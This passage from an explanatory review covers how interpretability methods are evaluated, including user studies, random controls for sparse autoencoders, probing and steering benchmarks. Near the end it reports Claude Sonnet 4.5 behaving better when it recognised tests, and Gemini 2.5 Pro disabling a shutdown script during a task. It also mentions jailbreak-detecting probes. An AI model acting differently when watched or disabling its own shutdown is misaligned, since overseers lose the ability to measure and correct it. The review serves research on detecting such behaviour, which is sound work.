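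In the simplified task, 183 online participants saw the plate, the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In a separate experiment, people made the decision themselves with the AI's recommendation and explanation. Participants who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, but those who made their own decisions trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. However, the people making their own decisions recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates.

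Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither simplified tasks nor ratings reliably predict results on real decisions, though their evidence against ratings is stronger. The preference people showed in the simplified task did not carry over to the real one, but a designer who followed it would have picked the explanation that better exposed errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments are clearer evidence against simplified tasks, because they measured performance on both kinds of task. Showing two coefficients made the model easiest to predict but made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

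One reason for such failures is that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues suggest another in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). People who rely on an AI's advice need to know when it is likely to be wrong, and prediction tasks do not measure whether they can tell. The researchers propose asking people to judge from the explanation whether the AI is uncertain. This task is still cheap and simplified, but it tests a judgment that the real decision requires. Doshi-Velez, who helped devise the 2017 scheme, co-wrote the paper.

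Ratings may not even distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics using practice puzzles with recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty, or "placebic", ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved up to five new puzzles without help.

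Among the 96 people who completed the survey, ratings did not differ significantly between groups for satisfaction with the practice (p = .504), satisfaction with the AI (p = .851) or how well it explained its moves (p = .213). But people who had received useful explanations did better on the new puzzles, with an average score of 0.129, than those who had received empty ones, who averaged 0.102 (p = .024). The scores rewarded speed and few moves. People without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the average of the group with useful explanations.

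With about 30 people per group, the survey could have missed moderate differences in satisfaction. The puzzle result is also fragile, because Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, which left 20 to 25 people per group. They wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tests ratings as a measure and not any explanation method. Still, a researcher relying on the survey alone would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations. The experiment also suggests that an empty explanation is a better control for user studies than no explanation, because it shows whether an explanation's content matters.

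Replacing experts with laypeople may do less harm than replacing the task. In Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment, heat maps helped online workers almost as much as they helped Siemens workers. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photos were right 76.7% of the time, while the five who saw GradCAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. Laypeople also did better with similar photos than with GradCAM maps. These are only two comparisons, and the second is tiny. Anyone can compare two photos of a circuit board, but laypeople would be a poor substitute for doctors reading a scan.

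### When a cheap test is worth running

The case for automatic scores rests partly on the weaknesses of user studies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* collects several arguments. User studies are slow and rarely comparable with one another, and they favour simple explanations that match what people expect. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far too many to test on people. An early user study may also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea before anyone has developed it properly.

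Automatic scores can take a lot of computation, though. Evaluating 18 methods with ROAR on three datasets, at five levels of removal and with five repetitions, required 18 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 1,350 training runs, or 75 per method. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task with people.

Automatic tests are most useful for rejecting methods. Attention's failure on the planted words is informative without any human experiment, and so is a map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized. These failures matter more to a user who wants to know how the model works than to one who only needs help checking an answer.

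Using a score to choose the most helpful method requires more evidence. *Position* proposes treating the link between a score and a particular task as a hypothesis to test. Researchers would compute the score for many methods, measure how well people do the task with each one, and check whether the score predicts the human results for methods that weren't used to select the score. With 20 methods, a correlation of about 0.44 would be statistically significant, compared with the 0.81 needed for six. At Colin and colleagues' prices, testing 20 methods would cost about $1,000 per task, plus the cost of a control group.

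Researchers would need to repeat the check once people start designing methods to score well. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends building such scores into model training. A model trained to produce low deletion scores could do so by becoming more sensitive to missing pixels, without its explanations becoming more useful to people.

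## Random controls and human tests for mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers in this field also use automatic scores to choose between methods, but a method can score well without explaining the model well. Several teams have checked the scores of one popular method, the sparse autoencoder, using random controls like those Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps.

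### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single position in the list, or neuron, often has no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction.

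A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite these activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A "feature" here is a direction inside the model, whereas in feature attribution it is a part of the input. The encoder works out how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active ones:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each feature, and f sets most of those strengths to zero. The W and b terms are weights and constants that the autoencoder learns, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

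‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Some versions, such as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

A made-up example with two neurons shows what the second term does. The activations are (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, reproduce the activations with zero error, and so does the third alone with strength 5. The total strength is 7 in the first solution and 5 in the second, so the solution with a single feature has the lower loss.

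Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues rewrote 512 neurons as 4,096 features in their main analysis and up to 131,072 in other runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method draws on decades of work on sparse coding. But the loss doesn't require a feature to correspond to a concept the model uses, so researchers have to check this separately.

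### Labels and their scores

People cannot read through tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model label them. It sees passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A language model then uses only this label to make predictions about other passages. There are three common versions of the test:

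- **Simulation:** the language model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- **Detection:** it picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- **Fuzzing:** it sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

These are forward simulation tests in which a language model replaces the human participant and predicts a feature's activation instead of a model's output. They test whether a reader can use a label to predict when the feature is active. They don't test how the feature affects the output of the model being explained, or whether that model learned the feature.

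### Randomizing the model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of them. The first was the model before any training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and randomized everything else.

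To create a case in which labelling should fail, the experimenters also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

They scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the inconsistent inputs were near chance. Several measures of reconstruction followed broadly the same pattern. In smaller models, the random versions had relatively low label scores, so the failure does not occur everywhere. The team also trained autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much text and got similar results.

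A high average label score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Another common measure is how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. This is also inconclusive, because a random model predicts very badly with or without the replacement.

### What a random network contains

Random networks still carry information about their input. The word "papers" enters as the same vector each time, and the random weights transform it in the same way each time. Heap and colleagues show why sparse structure can survive this. Suppose the activations are x = Dz plus some noise, where D holds the feature directions and only a few entries of z are not zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

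Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an autoencoder may still find it. In simulations, random networks with a non-linear step even made some data easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open whether language models mostly preserve the structure of text in this way or add to it. Either way, the autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly. Similarly, the outline of a bird in saliency maps came from the image, so it remained after the weights were randomized.

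In the examples Heap and colleagues print, features from random networks respond to single words or fragments, such as "papers", "trainers" and "Fest". One responds to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Some features from trained models are broader, including one for economic development and business.

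Defenders of sparse autoencoders made this point soon after the first version of the paper appeared. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that random networks score well because single-token features are the easiest to label. Another blames the evaluation method and would bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real models.

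The published version of the paper largely supports them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. A feature for one word scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it generally stayed lower. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. But entropy can't replace the label score, because it was also high for the inconsistent inputs, where the features made no sense.

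Bricken and colleagues had run their own random control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also found many single-token features in the shuffled model, and could not make sense of most of the others. They proposed a further check based on the model's output. The autoencoder receives activations from one point in the network and no information about what later layers do with them, so if a feature's effect on the output matches its label, the structure of the text alone cannot explain the match. A language model given only a feature's label was 74% accurate at picking out the tokens that the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

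Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they train the autoencoder again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

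A feature with a plausible label can still fail to reappear in another training run, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out, so stability adds information that the label score lacks. But stability is an imperfect test of individual features, because unstable ones may describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in each run together covered much the same region of the activation space, which each autoencoder had divided differently.

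### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They first tested autoencoders on synthetic data, where they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example combined about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

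In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions and still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. However, the directions in this data occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

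For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted autoencoders alongside each normal one. In the first, the decoder was frozen at random directions. In the second, the decoder could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

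The evaluation included two practical tests besides reconstruction and labels. In sparse probing, a simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one feature or a few. In causal editing, researchers replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

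These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

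Language models predicted a feature's activity from its label with 90% accuracy for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose decoder was kept near random. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

### How much of a score goes beyond the control

Two scores can look impressive and still differ very little in what they add. Suppose that chance is 0.50, a random control scores 0.72 and a trained method scores 0.75. The share of the trained method's gain over chance that goes beyond the control is

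(0.75 − 0.72) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 12%

The real probing scores are similar. With one feature, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.721 and the best control 0.692, so only 0.029 of the 0.221 above chance, or 13%, exceeds the control. A researcher who reports 0.72 against a chance level of 0.50 has therefore shown much less than it seems. This doesn't mean that 87% of the trained features are random, because the two autoencoders may detect the concept in different ways.

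The share is also uncertain, because each average comes from only three training runs and the difference of 0.029 is not statistically significant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin reports a wider problem with noise in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin says that two of its measures failed several checks and should not be used, and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

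Korznikov and colleagues write that their controls "match" fully trained autoencoders, which is too strong. Their main comparison uses the best control for each measure, and no single control was best on all of them. Across all models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The control that did best on labels and editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

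0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training is free to choose the second part, so the result can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept's direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn in this control, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is all that the label score measures. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for labels, and its features did much worse.

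Some of the editing results are also weak evidence about either kind of autoencoder. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the facts it should but fail to change the one it was meant to change. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The controls scored close to them there because neither kind did much useful editing.

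The two kinds of control support different conclusions. The fully random model in Heap and colleagues' experiment had learned nothing, so a high score could come only from the text, the network's design or the autoencoder. This casts doubt on the claim that a well-labelled feature reflects something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues used activations from a trained model, which contained everything the model had learned. A restricted autoencoder can score well on these activations because some of its 73,728 features will match a concept such as sentiment by chance. Its score therefore casts doubt on the claim that the autoencoder has found the right way to divide up the activations.

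Both results leave open the possibility that normal autoencoders find something in normal models. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend reporting all three controls for any new type of autoencoder and judging the gap on each measure separately.

### Testing vision features on people

Researchers have tested whether people can understand the internal features of image networks, often using feature visualization. This method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it to activate one part of the network as strongly as possible. The resulting images may not help people work out what the network responds to.

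*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic feature visualizations with a simple baseline, ordinary photos that strongly activate the same part of the network. In each trial, participants saw reference images for strong and weak activation and then chose which of two new photos would strongly activate that part. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references, 92% with photos, and close to the 50% chance level with no references. People were also faster and more confident with the photos.

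Photos did better again in a second experiment with 23 people, and there was no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Photos also did better on features that the inventors of the synthetic method had chosen as especially interpretable. The experimenters deliberately made the task easy by taking the new photos from the extremes of the activation range, so the accuracy figures are roughly an upper limit on how much the references can help.

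The inventors of feature visualizations hoped these synthetic images would show what causes a feature to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering part of a photo, such as a dog's head, would change the activation. The synthetic images helped little more than no images, and about as much as ordinary photos.

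In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later used the two-photo task to compare nine whole networks. Neither larger networks nor more training data made features easier to understand, and the newest networks appeared less interpretable than older ones.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in these comparisons. They replaced the strongly activating reference photos with photos from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to chance (50%), but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32. Participants could still use the weakly activating photos to rule out one of the answers.

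In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which reverses the ranking by leaving gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. As a share of the possible gain, the results are nearly equal, at 23 / 40 = 58% for ResNet-50 and 26.4 / 46.4 = 57% for ViT-B/32. The control shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but not that the opposite ranking is right.

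Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-photo task with two others, using features from sparse autoencoders. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photos that strongly activated a feature, and heat maps of where it was active in them. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photo. Others described the feature in words. The team scored the descriptions on how well they fitted the photos (chance was 0.19) and how well they agreed with other people's descriptions. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

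Two of the six models, both called ViT, were trained to classify labelled photos. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images, sometimes with captions, and can be used for many tasks.

| Model | Location score (chance 50) | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
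| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on location, fit and agreement. They also scored below the smaller ViT-S, though CLIP and DINOv3 were less than a point behind it on location. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location and agreement scores, so confidence was as poor a guide here as in the tests of saliency maps and decision aids.

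Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand. The correlation with the location score was 0.91, partly because the same kind of heat map supplied both the measure of area and the correct answers for the clicks. The relationship also held for the written descriptions, which the team scored without those answers.

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance. The correlations between performance on standard image tasks and the fit of descriptions included −0.60 for classification and −0.77 for marking out objects. Neither was significant, but with so few models a real trade-off could easily have gone undetected. The scores also depend on how the autoencoders extracted the features, so a foundation model could score badly because its autoencoder divided up the activations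 in an unhelpful way.

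## Judging mechanistic interpretability by concrete tasks

Random controls show how much of a sparse autoencoder's score reflects something learned, but not whether anyone should use the autoencoder. To find that out, researchers test it on a task that people can already do another way, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare it with a simple baseline method that needs little compute. Sparse autoencoders performed poorly in several of these comparisons in early 2025, which helped persuade Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change its strategy.

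### Probes for 113 concepts

The sparse probing tests use autoencoder probes, which are classifiers that detect a concept from a few autoencoder features. An ordinary probe uses all the model's activations, often with logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If one of the autoencoder's features represents the right concept, an autoencoder probe has less to learn and fewer chances to fit an accidental pattern, so it might do better when training examples are scarce or misleading.

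Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and picking out basketball players from a list of athletes. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained logistic regression on those features. The baselines were five standard classifiers that used the activations directly.

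With so many methods and settings to try, one can easily look best by luck. Suppose ten autoencoder probes all have a true AUC of 0.80 and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average and seem to beat a baseline whose true AUC is 0.82. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked a method using validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured only that method on fresh test data. They did this once with only the five baselines to choose from and once with autoencoder probes added.

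With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The probes gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer rare. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, they could no longer trust the validation data, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and found that the autoencoder probe had no advantage.

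Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on sentences translated into French because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. When every probe read only the last token of a text, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE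 Probing*, they write that they wanted autoencoders to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a task closer to a real safety use. Their probes had to recognise harmful requests, even when disguised by a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a harmful-looking text.

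The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, leaving out some jailbreaks and some harmless transformations. They combined these with prompts from other collections to make a second test set of 3,850 examples. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds of prompt. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could fit the training data and do well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on new kinds. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

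The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the real activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost useful information. The cause is unclear. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the linear probe combines many concepts. Or the model may represent it as one concept that the autoencoder failed to capture. In both cases, the linear probe is the better choice for someone who needs a detector.

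The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had released the ones used here, so they had no obvious motive to make the method look bad.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

Researchers can also use autoencoder features to steer a model towards a topic, by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder features with other methods of detecting and steering concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer.

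One of the simplest alternatives is difference in means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, averages them for texts without it, and subtracts:

w = mean(with) − mean(without)

In a made-up example with two neurons, the averages are (2, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (0, 4), which gives the direction (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. An activation of (3, 2) gets a detection score of 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Adding three times the direction changes the activation to (3, 5), which pushes the model towards the concept.

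A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. AxBench combines the three grades with a harmonic mean, which punishes any low grade. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, but an answer that gets 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
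|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a method introduced with AxBench | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

Steering with autoencoder features was far less effective than asking the model to include the concept. For detection, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the published labels of the autoencoder's own features, so the first autoencoder row tests whether each feature detects the concept its label names, and often it doesn't. In the second row, they instead used 144 labelled texts per concept to find the best feature, and detection rose to 0.917. Much of the poor detection result therefore comes from bad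 labels, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Choosing features with the labelled texts did not improve steering.

The word-count baseline scored 0.914 on the detection task without using any information from inside the Gemma models, while the best method scored 0.942. By the calculation used earlier for random controls, only (0.942 − 0.914) / (0.942 − 0.5) = 6% of the best method's gain over chance goes beyond counting words. A language model wrote the texts, and it seems to have used telltale vocabulary. The task can therefore identify a bad detector, but it can hardly show that reading activations is useful.

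Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal on steering. They labelled autoencoder features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active mainly in posts with that tag, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA result on several sites, though prompting still did better.

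The improvement is real, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. AxBench used a broad sample of features with their published labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches to popular topics. Prompting scores rose too, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. On the concept grade alone, though, the gap between feature steering and prompting had mostly closed. Most of the remaining loss was in fluency and following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model. They tuned the method on one layer and tested it on another held out from development, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

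### DeepMind's change of strategy

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the DeepMind team gave up the aim of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Researchers can rarely test such a goal directly, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. A proxy task is good if success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

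The team's main cautionary example is its own work on sparse autoencoders. During 2024 it improved how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024 about whether the technique was useful, and much more from trying to use it. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

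The team's favourite example is from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. Measured misalignment rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind post, directions from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better than this plain steering vector.

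This result was useful because the 0% figure could have misled anyone deciding whether to release the model. The 8% figure is harder to interpret. The true rate could be higher, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. A large enough change to the activations might also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model, so experiments like this need random vectors of the same size as a control.

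DeepMind's researchers also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model. They studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers clarified in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They saw nothing left to explain with a more sophisticated method, so they stopped there.

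### Practical tasks without people

Most of these tests involve no human participants. A program calculates the AUC of a probe, and a language model grades the steered answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme therefore classes them as functionally grounded evaluations, even though detecting harmful requests sounds more practical than counting the features in an explanation. Like other formal scores, they need to be validated with evidence that methods that do well on the proxy task also do well at the real goal.

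DeepMind's criterion is weaker because whether success would change a researcher's mind is a judgement, not a measurement. AxBench shows how such a judgement can go wrong. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but was worse at steering than the autoencoder features, so a researcher who used detection as a proxy for steering, which seems natural, would have chosen badly. Across the nine methods tested on both tasks, the rank correlation between average detection and steering scores is only 0.33, below the roughly 0.7 needed for statistical significance with nine methods.

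The language model that grades AxBench's answers is another proxy. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched the intended topic but got a concept grade of 0. They also asked Danish students to grade some answers. The students were somewhat more generous than a language model, but there was no clear sign that either favoured one steering method. That is reassuring about the ranking of methods, although the trial was small.

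Some tasks need less validation than others. Nobody has to understand the output of a probe that automatically blocks harmful requests. If the test prompts resemble what real users write, the probe's score directly measures how well it does its job, and the main uncertainty is whether future jailbreaks will look like the ones in the test. An AxBench score needs much more validation before it can support a claim that autoencoders will help researchers find a dangerous goal in some future model. Researchers can also overfit to a proxy task, for instance by building a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their plan to lie.

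### Lessons that carry over from explainable AI

A simple baseline serves much the same purpose as a no-explanation control. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people learned to predict a model from examples alone, so the improvement could not be credited to the explanations. Similarly, an AUC of 0.95 from a probe on autoencoder features is unimpressive if logistic regression on the raw activations reaches 0.96. But choosing a baseline takes more judgement than leaving out the explanations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment, the choice of baseline changed the autoencoder's win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%. Researchers therefore need to put as much effort into the baseline as into their own method, and should probably include word counts among the baselines for any text-based task.

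The baseline also has to serve the same purpose as the method it is compared with. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage in AxBench because Gemma was trained to follow instructions. Prompting is still a fair baseline if someone just wants a poem about baseball. But if a researcher wants to know whether a particular feature represents baseball, a successful prompt doesn't help, while a poem produced by amplifying that feature is good evidence that it does.

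Hase and Bansal withheld explanations for the cases that people had to predict, so that the explanations couldn't give away the answers. Researchers who study a model's internals similarly need separate data for finding a feature, choosing a method and testing it. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not always enough. The DeepMind probes with 20 features passed a test on familiar kinds of prompt but failed on new kinds, and the "living room" feature would have looked almost perfect if tested only in English.

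DeepMind's advice could be stricter here. It allows researchers to explore freely for a while and then look for a proxy task that fits what they have found. This is a sensible way to ground exploration, but researchers who pick the task after seeing their results can usually find one that makes the results look good, so the choice is fair only if the final test uses new data.

A convincing explanation may still be wrong in mechanistic interpretability, as with saliency maps. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian concepts with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, which responds to strings of numbers, predicted whether a headline came from the years of the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782. Morcos and Leavitt (2020) had warned about this problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*,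 using saliency maps and single neurons as examples. They argued that a vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even when it is inaccurate, and that researchers who look at only a handful of examples can pick those that suit their theory. They recommend using intuition as a starting point for falsifiable predictions.

The distinction between confirming a suspected fault and finding an unsuspected one may matter even more for mechanistic interpretability, because sparse autoencoders are supposed to be strongest at finding the unexpected. Smith and colleagues provide some evidence that they are. Autoencoder features led them to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the autoencoder with linear probes, and this may have helped the probes win. As they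 point out, the change slightly favoured the probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting and done worse on new prompts.

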